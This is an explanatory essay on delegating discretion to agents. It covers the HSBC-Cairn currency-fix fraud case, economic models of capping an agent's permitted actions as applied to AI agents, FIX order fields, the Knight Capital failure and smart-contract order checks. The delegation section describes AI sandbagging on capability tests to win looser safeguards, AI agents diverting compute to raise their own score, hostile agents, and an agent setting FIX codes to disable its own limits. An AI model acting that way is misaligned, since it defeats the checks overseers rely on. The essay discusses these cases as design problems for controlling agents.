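Cairn was selling a subsidiary in India for around $4 billion and planned to pay most of the proceeds to its shareholders in pounds. It had never made a currency trade of that size. In October 2011 its adviser, the investment bank Rothschild, ran a competition among nine banks.

HSBC's pitch offered Cairn several ways to buy the pounds. HSBC could act as Cairn's agent for a commission, sell the pounds at a fix, or make a "full-risk transfer", in which it would quote a rate immediately and charge for the risk that the price moved before it had bought the pounds. HSBC said it would like to carry out the trade in Cairn's "best interest" and would work with Cairn to "ensure best execution". It also told Cairn not to rely on any information in the pitch, and warned that a fix was among the riskiest methods.

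Johnson then spoke by phone to François Jarrosson, the Rothschild partner advising Cairn. Johnson said that for a fix at 11 o'clock, HSBC would ideally start buying at eight or nine, build up its holding gradually and "try and control the market" over the last 20 minutes to give Cairn a fair price. He said HSBC would aim to make a small profit, and that with only 30 minutes' notice it would have a lot to buy and would "cause a lot of noise".

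Jarrosson asked whether HSBC would share the profit if it bought the pounds for much less than the fix. Johnson refused and said that banks offering a discount on the fix intended to recover it by ramping. In the passages the court quotes, he condemns ramping by other banks but never explicitly says that HSBC won't do it.

Cairn chose HSBC in late October, and the two signed a mandate letter. HSBC would sell the pounds "principal-to-principal", with each party dealing for its own account. If Cairn wanted a fix, it had to tell HSBC the full amount at least two hours before it. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2019), Cairn could instead choose a full-risk transfer at the market rate plus at most 100 pips. The letter incorporated an earlier agreement under which neither party was the other's fiduciary or adviser. As Johnson later pointed out, the letter did not restrict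 how HSBC could acquire the pounds or how much it could earn.

### The afternoon of 7 December

Before Cairn placed its order, Johnson, who was in New York, messaged an HSBC trader in London that he had left his watch in a hotel. Prosecutors said he used "watch" as a code word to tell the trader to buy pounds. That trader and several others began buying shortly afterwards.

At 1:56 p.m. Cairn ordered £1.2 billion at the 3 p.m. fix. At 2:28 it raised the order to about £2.25 billion, and Johnson reacted with "fucking Christmas!" Cairn gave HSBC 64 minutes' notice of the original amount and 32 minutes' of the increase, instead of the agreed two hours.

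At 2:54 HSBC was still £1.2 billion short. Johnson called Stuart Scott, who was overseeing the trade in London, and said Cairn would "squeal" if the rate went above $1.5730, so "we should probably make sure we don't ramp it up through there". He added that HSBC could "afford to go short some". This could mean selling some pounds to hold the price down, or buying less than the full amount and supplying the rest from HSBC's own holdings.

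Frank Cahill, the trader filling the order, bought £1.2 billion in the last six minutes, or £200 million a minute. The pound reached its highest price of the day at the 3 p.m. fix. Other HSBC traders had bought more pounds than the order needed, and they sold the surplus near the peak. HSBC's total profit was about $7 million.

When Cairn asked about the spike that afternoon, Scott said the Russian central bank had also been buying pounds, and Johnson added that the Russians were "always selling dollars". The next day Johnson told a colleague, "we said the usual, Russian names, other central banks". HSBC refunded 2.5 pips, or $562,500.

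| | Dollars per pound | Pips above the rate when Cairn ordered | Extra cost on £2.25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market rate when Cairn ordered | 1.5630 | 0 | $0 |
| Cairn's final price, after the refund | 1.57160 | 86 | $19.35 million |
| The 3 p.m. fix | 1.57185 | 88.5 | $19.9 million |
| Highest price for a full-risk transfer | 1.5730 | 100 | $22.5 million |

Buying £2.25 billion in about an hour would have raised the price even if HSBC had done it as quietly as possible, so the $19.35 million does not measure the damage from ramping. Measuring that damage would require estimating what the fix would have been if HSBC had bought as quietly as it could. In *FX Fraud Decision Tests Limits Of Right-To-Control Theory*, the lawyers Eisenstadt, Kendall and colleagues (2019) criticized the government's apparent view that it could prove economic facts "through assumptions alone".

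### Two readings of the evidence

According to the government, Johnson assured Rothschild that HSBC would not ramp the fix, then discussed with Scott how far they could push the price before Cairn complained. The limit of $1.5730 was the most Cairn would have paid for a full-risk transfer.

On Johnson's reading, he had told Rothschild that HSBC would buy before the fix, that this could raise the price, especially at short notice, and that HSBC meant to profit. On the same reading, he was telling Scott at 2:54 to keep the price down.

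The recorded words fit both readings. An instruction not to ramp the price "through" $1.5730 sets a ceiling, but it also suggests that Johnson would tolerate ramping below it. Johnson had warned Rothschild about late notice, and Cairn's late notice explains some of the rush, but it doesn't explain the story about the Russian central bank or the surplus pounds.

Cahill testified that Johnson gave him no direct instructions and that he traded as he normally did, alternating aggressive buying with pauses to let the price settle. The Second Circuit noted in 2019 that he knew of no promise not to ramp the price, and that he would have traded less aggressively if his aim had been to keep it as low as possible. His testimony weakens the claim that Johnson ordered something unusual, but it also suggests that Cahill was never told what Johnson had told Rothschild in October.

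Johnson also argued that a full-risk transfer would have cost Cairn more. At the maximum charge of 100 pips, it would have cost 14 pips, or $3.15 million, more than Cairn's final price. But HSBC could have charged less than the maximum, and below 86 pips the full-risk transfer would have been cheaper.

### The conviction and its reversal

Prosecutors offered the jury two theories of wire fraud, or fraud carried out through electronic communications. Under the misappropriation theory, Johnson owed Cairn a duty of trust and secretly used its confidential information against it. Under the "right-to-control" theory, he misled Cairn about how HSBC would trade, depriving it of information it needed to decide what to do with its own assets.

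The jury found Johnson guilty of conspiracy and eight counts of wire fraud without specifying which theory it accepted. He received a two-year prison sentence and a $300,000 fine.

In 2019 the appeals court upheld the conviction on the right-to-control theory alone. It accepted that Johnson had told Rothschild that HSBC would buy before the fix, but held that he had misrepresented how HSBC would do so. In its view, this could be fraud even if HSBC never breached the contract.

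The Supreme Court rejected the right-to-control theory in another case, *Ciminelli v. United States*, in 2023. It held that the wire fraud law covers only traditional property interests, according to the law firm WilmerHale's analysis, *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases*. The US government then dropped its attempt to extradite Scott from Britain, Lambert (2024) reported in *Johnson Bid to Vacate Conviction Denied*. Johnson had already served his sentence, but he asked the trial court to set his conviction aside. The judge refused, concluding that the jury would have convicted him of misappropriation anyway.

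The appeals court reversed that decision on 17 July 2025. It had to decide whether this jury really had relied on the misappropriation theory, and it had "grave doubt" because the case for that theory was weak in two respects:

- The contract disclaimed any fiduciary duty. A jury could still find one, but only on very strong evidence that Johnson had deliberately created it.
- A currency dealer cannot stop trading when it learns of a client's order, and it has to buy before a large fix to fill the order. The government had not shown that HSBC's use of Cairn's information was abnormal, and Cahill's testimony suggested the opposite.

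The court said the evidence was clear that Johnson misled Cairn immediately after the trade about why the price had risen so much. It called the inference that he had intentionally ramped the fix "strong", and said it was indisputable that he had led Cairn to believe HSBC would not do so. The court said these facts made a textbook case of right-to-control fraud, but that this kind of fraud was no longer a crime under the wire fraud law.

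In the Manning decision, the SEC could use the law of agency to settle what the customer's order left open, but Cairn's contract ruled out the relationship that would have imposed an agent's duties. WilmerHale describes a similar result in *United States v. Bogucki*. Prosecutors accused a bank's head of currency trading of trading ahead of a corporate client, and the judge acquitted him without leaving the decision to the jury. The client's agreement disclaimed any fiduciary relationship, and the judge concluded that no reasonable jury could find that the client had been entitled to give weight to the trader's statements.

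### What the industry and regulators have said since

The *FX Global Code* is a voluntary set of principles from the Global Foreign Exchange Committee (GFXC), which was founded in 2017 as a forum of central banks and private firms. Under the code, a dealer that trades as a counterparty should use any discretion fairly and without intending to disadvantage the client. The dealer should also tell clients where it has discretion and how it may use it.

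A dealer with an order at a fix may trade before, during or after the minutes that determine the benchmark, provided it does not intentionally harm the client's price. The code's examples of unacceptable conduct include buying shortly before those minutes in a way that intentionally harms the client, and buying more than the client wants within seconds of them to inflate the price. Buying £1.2 billion in six minutes could therefore be acceptable or not, depending on the dealer's intention.

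The code uses "pre-hedging" only for managing the risk of orders that the dealer expects but has not yet received. Pre-hedging must be designed to benefit the client, and a dealer acting as an agent should not do it at all. In a letter in The Full FX's *Pre-Hedging* (2021), the committee's chair, Guy Debelle, and Harri Vikstedt, who led its work on the subject, wrote that buying before a fix to fill an order the dealer has already accepted is "hedging", though the rules on fixes still apply. By that definition, HSBC was hedging when it bought pounds for Cairn after 1:56 p.m., and only its earlier purchases could have been pre-hedging.

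The court used the same word for pre-hedging and for trading for the bank's own profit, and wrote that the line between them was blurry because a dealer doesn't know how many pounds it needs until it sees the fix. Lambert (2025), in *The Last Look…*, a column by a trade journalist who had long considered the conviction wrong, calls that explanation mistaken. Cairn ordered a fixed number of pounds, so an auditor could have compared HSBC's total purchases with a known figure. The court's explanation would be right if Cairn had instead fixed the number of dollars to exchange, since $3.5 billion buys about £14 million more at $1.56 a pound than at $1.57.

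The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate more than 95% of the world's securities markets, consulted on pre-hedging in November 2024 and issued a definition and recommendations as guidance for regulators in its final report (IOSCO, 2025). According to the law firm CMS, pre-hedging under this definition ends once the client has agreed the terms or irrevocably accepted a quote, so HSBC's last six minutes of buying would not count as pre-hedging.

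The final version also changed the definition to require that the dealer intend to benefit the client. A dealer that buys early in order to hurt a client is therefore not pre-hedging at all, so a checker has to judge the dealer's motive before even applying the label.

IOSCO recommends that dealers disclose their pre-hedging practices, seek clients' consent at the start of the relationship, let them withdraw it and keep adequate records. In 2024 it had asked whether to cap the amount of pre-hedging and whether to require dealers to share the benefits with clients. It decided against detailed guidance on either point, according to Linklaters' *IOSCO finalises guidance on pre-hedging*, a law firm's summary. Some clients wanted more, including one quoted in The DESK's *IOSCO sets pre-hedging guard rails, amid calls for ban* who would accept the practice only if the broker and client agreed the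 "precise nature and purpose" of the broker's activity beforehand.

Each regulator can decide whether to adopt the recommendations. The committee behind the code considers them broadly consistent with its own principle and expects to discuss pre-hedging in its 2027 review, according to Lambert's *FX Code Review will Include Digital Asset Tech, Assess Pre-Hedging Guidance* (2026).

### Terms that would have settled the dispute

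Someone checking only the mandate letter and the record of the sale would have found nothing wrong with the price, because HSBC delivered the pounds at the published 3 p.m. rate. Four written terms would have let them check how HSBC bought the pounds as well.

The letter said that HSBC was a counterparty, but HSBC had promised in its pitch to seek "best execution", and Johnson had described on the phone how HSBC would buy. The letter could have specified which of these assurances were binding. If Cairn also wanted loyalty, it could have paid HSBC a commission to act as its agent.

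The letter could have required HSBC to spread its purchases over the two hours before the fix, but it would then also have needed a rule for late orders. If HSBC had insisted on two hours' notice of the full amount, the increase at 2:28 would have moved the whole order to the 5 p.m. fix. HSBC could then have bought more slowly, but Cairn would have borne the risk of price changes for two more hours.

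A cap on HSBC's share of all trading, say 20%, would be hard to check because no single exchange records every currency trade. A limit of £30 million a minute would be easier to check, since an auditor would need only HSBC's records. The limit would have to cover every HSBC trader, or the bank could buy through another desk. At that pace, HSBC could have bought only £1.92 billion between 1:56 and 3 p.m., so the letter would also have to specify whether HSBC would buy the remaining £330 million later at its own risk or Cairn would pay the rate at a later fix.

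A two-hour average price is harder for a dealer to move than a one-minute fix. Suppose a dealer pushes the price up by 60 pips for the last six minutes before 3 p.m. and keeps it there during the fix. At a one-minute fix, Cairn's order would cost $13.5 million more. If the client instead paid the average price over the two hours to 3 p.m., weighting every minute equally, the average would rise by only three pips, adding $675,000. Finance Magnates reported that WM later widened its fixing window to five minutes, which makes a brief push less effective. But a dealer that bought heavily from 2:54 to 3:00 would still be buying throughout the first half of that window.

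The market rate at the moment of the order is even harder to manipulate, because nothing HSBC does afterwards can change it. Cairn could have got this benchmark by choosing the full-risk transfer, at a charge of up to $22.5 million. HSBC could still have raised the rate by buying beforehand if it had guessed when the order was coming. The letter would also have had to restrict those earlier purchases, and an auditor would have needed HSBC's own trading records to check them.

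## The economics of how much latitude to grant

A limit of £30 million a minute would have kept HSBC from rushing its purchases before the fix, but also from buying faster when sellers were plentiful. Economists call the question of how tightly to restrict an informed agent the delegation problem, which Bengt Holmström introduced in 1977. In the basic version, the agent knows something the principal doesn't and wants something slightly different. The principal cannot use payments to influence the agent's choice and can only specify which actions are permitted. The agent then picks its favorite of those.

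### The standard case

Let *θ* (theta) stand for the circumstances that only the agent can see. It can be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely. The principal wants the action to equal *θ*, while the agent wants it to equal *θ* + *b*, where *b* is the agent's bias and measures how far their interests diverge. Each loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the action they wanted, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

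Suppose the principal permits any action up to a cap *c*, which is at least *b*. When *θ* is below *c* − *b*, the agent takes its favorite action and the principal loses *b*². When *θ* is higher, the agent stops at the cap and the principal loses (*c* − *θ*)². Averaging over all values of *θ* gives the principal's expected loss:

*b*²(*c* − *b*) + [(1 − *c*)³ + *b*³]/3

The slope of this expression in *c* is *b*² − (1 − *c*)². Raising the cap therefore reduces the loss while 1 − *c* is larger than *b* and increases it once 1 − *c* is smaller, so the best cap is 1 − *b* for any bias up to one half. Arve and Honryo (2015), in *Delegation and Communication*, give the same cap and the resulting loss, *b*²(1 − 4*b*/3).

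With a bias of 0.1, the best cap is 0.9, and the agent reaches it whenever *θ* is above 0.8. The average *θ* in those cases is 0.9, the same as the cap. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) states the general principle that the best cap is the action the principal would choose knowing only that the agent has reached the cap.

| Bias | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with one fixed action (0.5) |
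|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0417 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0747 | 0.1600 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

When the bias is small, most of the benefit comes from letting the agent decide. At a bias of 0.1, full freedom cuts the loss from 0.0833 under a fixed action to 0.0100, and adding the cap removes only 13% of the remaining loss. At 0.4, the loss from an unrestricted agent is almost twice that from a fixed action, but a capped agent is still slightly better than a fixed action. At 0.5, the agent has no discretion because it always wants at least 0.5 and so always chooses the cap.

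*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) concludes that delegating to an AI in a specific context can be rational even if its values differ from the user's, because the AI may know more or be able to do more. Delegating everything, however, requires near-perfect alignment.

### The cap as a limit price

Suppose a customer wants to buy XYZ shares today. The right bid is between $50 and $51, depending on how many sellers turn up, which only the broker can see. The broker earns a commission only if the order fills, so it prefers to bid ten cents more than the customer wants. In the standard case, the best limit for the customer to set is $50.90.

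A limit of $50.90 on a buy order is below the highest price the customer would ever want to pay. When the right bid is $51, the limit makes the broker bid ten cents too little, and the customer may miss the shares. The customer accepts this because the limit also stops the broker from bidding $50.95 when the right bid is $50.85.

In the 80% of cases where the right bid is below $50.80, the limit has no effect and the broker bids ten cents too much. Tightening the limit would not help, because at $50.80 the expected loss is back to 0.0100, the same as with no limit.

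In the standard case, a more elaborate set of permissions, such as several separate price ranges, doesn't serve the customer better than a single range. Arve and Honryo credit Melumad and Shibano's *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (1991) with comparing all possible sets and finding that the best one is a single interval. A limit price, which is easy to check, is therefore also the best rule available under these assumptions.

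The agent's latitude should also shrink as its interests diverge from the principal's. If the agent's bias is *b*, it uses actions from *b* to 1 − *b*, so each increase in the bias narrows the range by twice as much. FINRA used similar reasoning when it proposed an exemption for flat-fee accounts.

### When a single interval is not best

*Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives a simple example in which a cap is not the best rule. Suppose the right action is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the agent always wants 0.1 more. If the principal permits only 0.4 and 0.9, the agent picks the right one each time, and the loss is zero. When 0.4 is right, for instance, the agent wants 0.5, which is closer to 0.4 than to 0.9. The best cap is 0.9, but it lets the agent choose 0.5 when 0.4 is right, for an expected loss of 0.005. A user whose AI agent needs either a $40 software plan or a $90 one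 should therefore name the two plans instead of setting a $90 limit.

An interval remains best if high values of *θ* don't become rare too quickly. Under the condition Ball and Gao use, with a constant bias of 0.1, the probability density of *θ* can't fall by more than about 10% for each 0.01 increase in *θ*. The bias can also vary with *θ*, for instance if an agent exaggerates more on expensive purchases. Melumad and Shibano found that if the bias is sensitive enough to *θ*, the best set contains just two actions. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) worked out the best set more generally and showed that intervals are optimal when preferences are sufficiently aligned.

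Ball and Gao change a different assumption by making the agent work to find out *θ*. An agent told to book a hotel for $100 to $300 might pick one at $200 without checking what the trip requires. Their solution often includes both a cap and a gap around the choice the agent would favor if uninformed. If the user rules out hotels between $180 and $220, the agent has more reason to do the research instead of guessing. Under some assumptions about the effort research takes, the principal even prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none, because the principal gives up less when restricting the choices to punish the biased agent for staying ignorant.

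The agent could also show the principal the evidence and let them decide together. In Arve and Honryo's model, the agent can withhold what it knows but cannot lie about it. The joint decision is *θ* + *ab*, where *b* is the agent's bias and *a* is its influence, from 0 to 1, so the principal's loss is (*ab*)². With a bias of 0.1, this loss is smaller than the loss under the cap unless the agent's influence is above about 0.93. A user who approves every request out of habit gives the agent an influence of 1, which raises the loss to 0.0100, more than under the cap. The comparison leaves out the time the user spends on joint decisions, and saving that time is often the reason for delegating.

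### When nobody knows the bias

The user of an AI agent rarely knows its bias. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply the standard model to an agent whose bias is uncertain. If the bias has mean *m* and variance *v*, the best cap is 1 − √(*m*² + *v*), provided this cap is at least as high as any bias the agent might have. For example, if the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the best cap is about 0.86, compared with 0.9 when the bias is known to be 0.1. Uncertainty about an agent's bias is therefore a reason to restrict the agent more, even if its average bias is no higher.

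Asking the agent about its bias doesn't help, because if a user offered a looser cap to agents that report a small bias, every agent would report one. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a single cap does at least as well as any menu of permitted sets. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* reaches the same conclusion for a principal whose utility is sufficiently concave, meaning roughly that large errors do disproportionate harm.

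AI companies already tie safeguards to capability test results, but a capable system can deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a weaker system has a bias of 0.1 and should get a cap of 0.9, while a stronger one has a bias of 0.3 and should get a cap of 0.7. The stronger system can fail the test on purpose and get the looser cap. Bergemann and colleagues show that if bias rises with capability, setting caps by test results is no better than giving every system the same cap. If bias falls with capability, the tests work perfectly in their model, because the stronger system should get the looser cap and a weaker one can't fake the capability needed to get it.

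Users may also misjudge the bias. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) provides evidence from a laboratory experiment that people project both general human traits and their own onto generative AI. The paper's model shows how such mistakes can distort delegation decisions. In the standard case, a user who sets a cap of 0.9 for an agent whose actual bias is 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.063, compared with 0.054 under the correct cap of 0.7.

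The consequences are much worse if the agent is hostile. In the standard model, it doesn't matter whether the principal permits actions near zero, because the agent would never choose them. A hostile agent could choose zero when the right action is 0.9, for a loss of 0.81. A user who can't rule out a hostile agent should remove permissions that a well-meaning agent would never use. For an AI agent that buys things, this could mean setting a minimum order size or a list of approved sellers, as well as a maximum price.

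*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies an AI that advises on which patients to treat and is either fully aligned or trying to do harm. The designer controls the AI by choosing what patient data it sees. Suppose the designer knows that 25% of patients need treatment and gives the AI only a characteristic that separates 1% of patients from the rest. The AI can lie about the small group, but no lie consistent with the 25% figure would justify treating the other 99%. It can therefore cause wrongful treatment of at most 1% of patients. This restriction works more like a trading order's quantity limit than its price limit.

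### When nobody knows the odds

The standard case also assumes that the principal knows how likely each value of *θ* is, but a user giving an agent a new kind of task may not know this. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluates each rule by its worst-case loss. By that measure, no fixed set of permissions beats full freedom for biases up to one half. The cap of 1 − *b* does equally well, since both have a worst-case loss of *b*², so a user who is unsure of the odds can keep the cap without increasing the worst-case loss.

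A random rule can do better. The best one always permits a default action, rules out everything just above it, and sometimes permits a higher range with randomly chosen ends. With a bias of 0.5, the default is about 0.41 and the gap extends to 0.59. The agent can depart far from the default when it has a good reason, but it can't go slightly above it. The worst expected loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.17. With a bias of 0.1, however, it falls by only about a hundredth of 1%, so randomizing is hardly worthwhile for a nearly aligned agent. An auditor would also need evidence that the draw was random.

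The same rule is still best if the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias, which is a more realistic requirement for AI agents. If the principal knows the average circumstances but not the full odds, Jia finds that the best rule is a randomly chosen cap, which the agent learns before it acts.

### Several decisions and hidden actions

An AI agent may make dozens of purchases for one user, who can limit each purchase, the total, or both. McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) find in *Prior-Free Delegation* that a separate rule for each decision is enough when the principal knows nothing about how circumstances vary or are related across decisions. Their result requires that losses add up across decisions and that preferences have a similar structure in each. They contrast it with earlier work by Frankel, in which the principal knows how likely different circumstances are and does better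 by restricting a weighted sum of the actions. Under such a restriction, an agent that spends more on one purchase must spend less on another. A total budget is therefore more useful when the user has a good idea of what the purchases should cost in total.

A cap also requires someone to observe the action it limits. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what it is authorized to do, and allows for actions that the principal observes imperfectly. In the model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), an AI agent divides computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task that raises its own score. The firm's owner can decide how much capacity to give the agent but can't enforce how the agent uses it. Similarly, Cairn could check the rate it paid but not how HSBC was buying.

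### Payments and rewards

Payments can change the result. If the agent pays 2*b* per unit of the action, it maximizes −(*a* − *θ* − *b*)² − 2*ba*, where *a* is now the action. Its best choice is *a* = *θ*, which is what the principal wants, and the principal doesn't need to know *θ*. For human agents, such schemes cost money or require a contract. Foerster and Habermacher (2025), in *Authority, communication, and internal markets*, allow fees and side payments between the principal and the agent. They find that the principal then makes the choice that maximizes the two parties' combined payoff, which can mean delegating a decision the principal would otherwise have kept.

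For an AI agent, the payment could be a reward during training, which Bergemann and colleagues point out need not cost money. In one of their examples, a weaker AI that can detect a stronger AI's bias chooses the stronger AI's reward schedule from a set. With the right set, the stronger AI takes the action humans want, even if the weaker AI is also biased. But this depends on the agent responding to rewards as the model assumes, and rewards are mainly a tool for developers. A user deciding what an agent may do on a computer can usually only allow or forbid actions, as in the original delegation problem.

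A limit on the agent can also give the user a reason to lie. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, considers an automated bidder that may bid no more than 40% of the value the user reports. If an item is worth $100 to the user and the best bid is $50, an honest report allows a bid of only $40, so the user does better by reporting $125. Dube imposed a similar cap on language models from five providers and found that users could gain by exaggerating on every model. A fixed limit of $40 would remove the reason to lie but would also rule out the best bid. Under the percentage rule, an auditor would find no breach, because $50 is 40% of the reported value, even though it is half of what the item was worth to the user.

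## Order messages and checks before execution

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that financial markets need a language for delegated software action. The FIX protocol, in use since the 1990s, already provides much of one for single orders. Investors, brokers and exchanges use it to send each other orders as messages in which each term has its own numbered field. An industry body, the FIX Trading Community, maintains the protocol.

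### One order in FIX

Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares of XYZ, but only if the price rises to $51 today. The broker should then show other traders a price of $51.00, but it may pay up to $51.05 and choose when to buy. The customer's software could send a message with these fields, among others:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 54, side | Buy | |
| 55, symbol | XYZ | |
| 38, order quantity | 1,000 | |
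| 40, order type | 4 | Stop-limit order |
| 99, stop price | 51.00 | The trigger |
| 44, price | 51.00 | The limit price, which other traders can see |
| 59, time in force | 0 | Good for today only |
| 18, execution instruction | 1 | Not held (5 would mean held) |
| 388, discretion instruction | 0 | Measure the discretion from the displayed price |
| 389, discretion offset value | 0.05 | The broker may go this far beyond it |
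| 842, discretion offset type | 0 | The offset is a price |

The FIX Trading Community explains that the discretion fields let a trader display one price and accept trades at another. To find the most the broker may pay, a checker therefore has to add five cents to the $51.00 in the price field (field 44). A program that read only field 44 would wrongly refuse a purchase at $51.03. The customer has a good reason to hide the extra five cents, since a seller who saw it would ask for $51.05.

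Suppose the customer instead enters 5 as the offset. If the offset type is ticks, and a tick (the smallest price step) is one cent, the maximum is still $51.05. If the customer omits the type, FIX treats the offset as a price and the maximum becomes $56.00. If the type is basis points, or hundredths of a percent, the maximum is $51.0255. Shares don't trade at that price, so another field specifies which way to round it.

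The offset can also start from a moving price. *FIX 5.0 : DiscretionInst &lt;388&gt; field*, from the software vendor OnixS, lists options including the last trade price, the midpoint between the best bid and offer, and the volume-weighted average price (VWAP). To check an order tied to the midpoint, an auditor needs both the order message and a record of the midpoint at the time of each trade.

FIX also has separate codes for the two kinds of trigger that FINRA requires brokers to label differently. In the FIX Trading Community's list of order types, codes 3 and 4 are stop and stop-limit orders triggered by a trade, and R and S are the versions triggered by a quotation.

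The codes for "not held" and best execution share a field and are much less precise. A checker still has to judge how well the broker used its discretion.

A permission format also needs a rule for what a missing field means. Under the FIX Trading Community's *Trade Appendix*, an order with no time in force is a day order. But if an order lacks the code by which a customer consents to the broker taking the other side of the trade, the two firms have to agree on what the omission means.

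A sender can use two further codes to ask the recipient to ignore its checks on an order's price or total value. An AI agent that can write the whole message could therefore ask for its own limits to be switched off. A program outside the agent should fill in those fields or refuse messages that contain the codes.

The broker replies with execution reports. According to the FIX Trading Community (2023), the quantity executed so far plus the quantity remaining should generally equal the quantity ordered. A customer who doesn't recognize a trade can reject it with a "don't know trade" message. But the broker writes the reports, so a checker who doesn't trust the broker also needs the exchange's records.

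### Settings for trading algorithms

Customers who use a broker's trading algorithm often want to specify more than a price and a deadline. Zoltan Feledy recalls in *FIXatdl* that once algorithms became common, orders had to specify how to trade as well as what to trade. FIX had no standard fields for details such as the start time or whether to take part in auctions, so firms added their own.

The FIX Algorithmic Trading Definition Language (FIXatdl), officially released in 2010, lets a broker describe an algorithm's settings in a file that other software can read. The FIX Trading Community's *Technical Specification* explains that the format is useful because people can interpret an English description differently. A file for a VWAP algorithm might require a start time, an end time and a maximum share of market volume between 1% and 30%. The customer's software reads the file, displays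 a matching order form, and can reject an entry of 50% before sending the order.

The file describes the order form, not the algorithm's behavior. If the customer sets a maximum of 10% and the algorithm accounts for 15% of the day's trading, the order was valid but the broker exceeded the limit. An auditor could discover this from the broker's trades and the market's total volume, but not from the file. The broker also decides which settings to offer, so a customer can limit purchases to £30 million a minute only if the broker has included that option.

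### The broker as gatekeeper

In the United States, an order that is valid in FIX still has to pass the checks of the broker that connects to the exchange. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It covers brokers trading for customers, brokers trading for themselves, and customers who direct their own trading through a broker's connection. The SEC set out its main requirements in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The broker needs controls reasonably designed to block:

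- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a total credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders that exceed suitable limits on price or size, either one by one or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

The broker must also keep a written description of these controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

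The broker's system is an enforcement point, a place outside the agent where a check can refuse an action. It is separate from a customer's trading program, but when the fault is in the broker's own software, the broker is checking itself.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital belonged to the same group as Knight Securities, the firm in the earlier dispute over not-held orders. Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of US trading in listed shares. Its routing program, SMARS, split incoming "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other venues.

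An old function in the router, Power Peg, had counted the shares executed for each parent order and stopped when the order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router's code without retesting Power Peg.

When Knight installed new code on SMARS's eight servers in late July 2012, a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag that had formerly switched on Power Peg. On 1 August, flagged orders that reached the missed server started Power Peg, which sent child orders without counting what it had already traded.

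In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million. Staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

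The executions averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of a single order would have allowed most of them. Knight had a price cap, which kept child orders within 9.5% of the best quote at the time the parent order arrived. It did not apply to these 212 orders, which had come in before the market opened. Even if it had applied, it would have allowed any number of orders at ordinary prices. If each order can be worth up to *m* and an agent can send *n* of them, the total can reach *nm*, so a bound on *m* alone does not bound the total.

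Knight also had a $2 million limit on the total position in the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no automatic control enforced it. That morning, Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit could have stopped the trading almost immediately. Instead, Knight relied on staff watching a screen that did not display the limits, gave no alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

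The SEC also criticized Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This check doesn't require estimating a reasonable size or price. If customers have ordered 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, the next purchase is unauthorized, however small. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the parent orders were filled, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

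### Which total to limit

A running total has to include orders still in progress. Suppose a user limits an AI agent to $10,000 of purchases and the agent sends five $3,000 orders at once. If the checker counts only completed purchases, all five pass and the agent spends $15,000. Knight's position limits for some of its trading groups also left out orders still in progress.

Let *F* be the amount already spent, *O* the most that the open orders could cost, and *x* the most that the new order could cost. With a total limit of *B*, the checker should accept the new order only if *F* + *O* + *x* ≤ *B*. It would then accept three of the five orders.

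The user also has to choose which amount to limit. Knight's unwanted purchases and short sales totaled $6.65 billion but differed by only about $350 million. A $500 million limit on the difference could have let both keep growing.

A limit on holdings doesn't restrict how often the agent trades. An agent that may hold no more than $10,000 of shares could still buy and sell them 50 times in a week. If each round trip costs 0.1%, the user loses $500 to trading costs even though the agent never exceeds its limit. Brokers have depleted discretionary accounts in much the same way. A limit on losses or on total purchases would stop this. Knight had automatic loss limits, but only for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

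These totals cover only the trades the checker can see. An agent with accounts at two brokers could spend $10,000 at each, and neither broker would find anything wrong.

### Signed orders and solvers

On some blockchain exchanges, a program called a smart contract does the final check. It runs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single firm controls, and can transfer digital tokens. On CoW Protocol, a user signs an order with a private key, which produces a signature that others can't forge. The order specifies what to sell, what to buy, the minimum to receive and when the offer expires. Competing traders or programs, called solvers, bid to fill it. The smart contract checks the signature and refuses any trade that would give the user less than the minimum.

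UniswapX uses a similar arrangement. In its Dutch auctions, the amount the user must receive starts high and falls to a minimum that the user has signed. An order might require 1,020 tokens at first and 1,000 a minute later. Solvers, which UniswapX calls fillers, compete to accept the order first, and the contract rejects any fill below the amount required at that moment.

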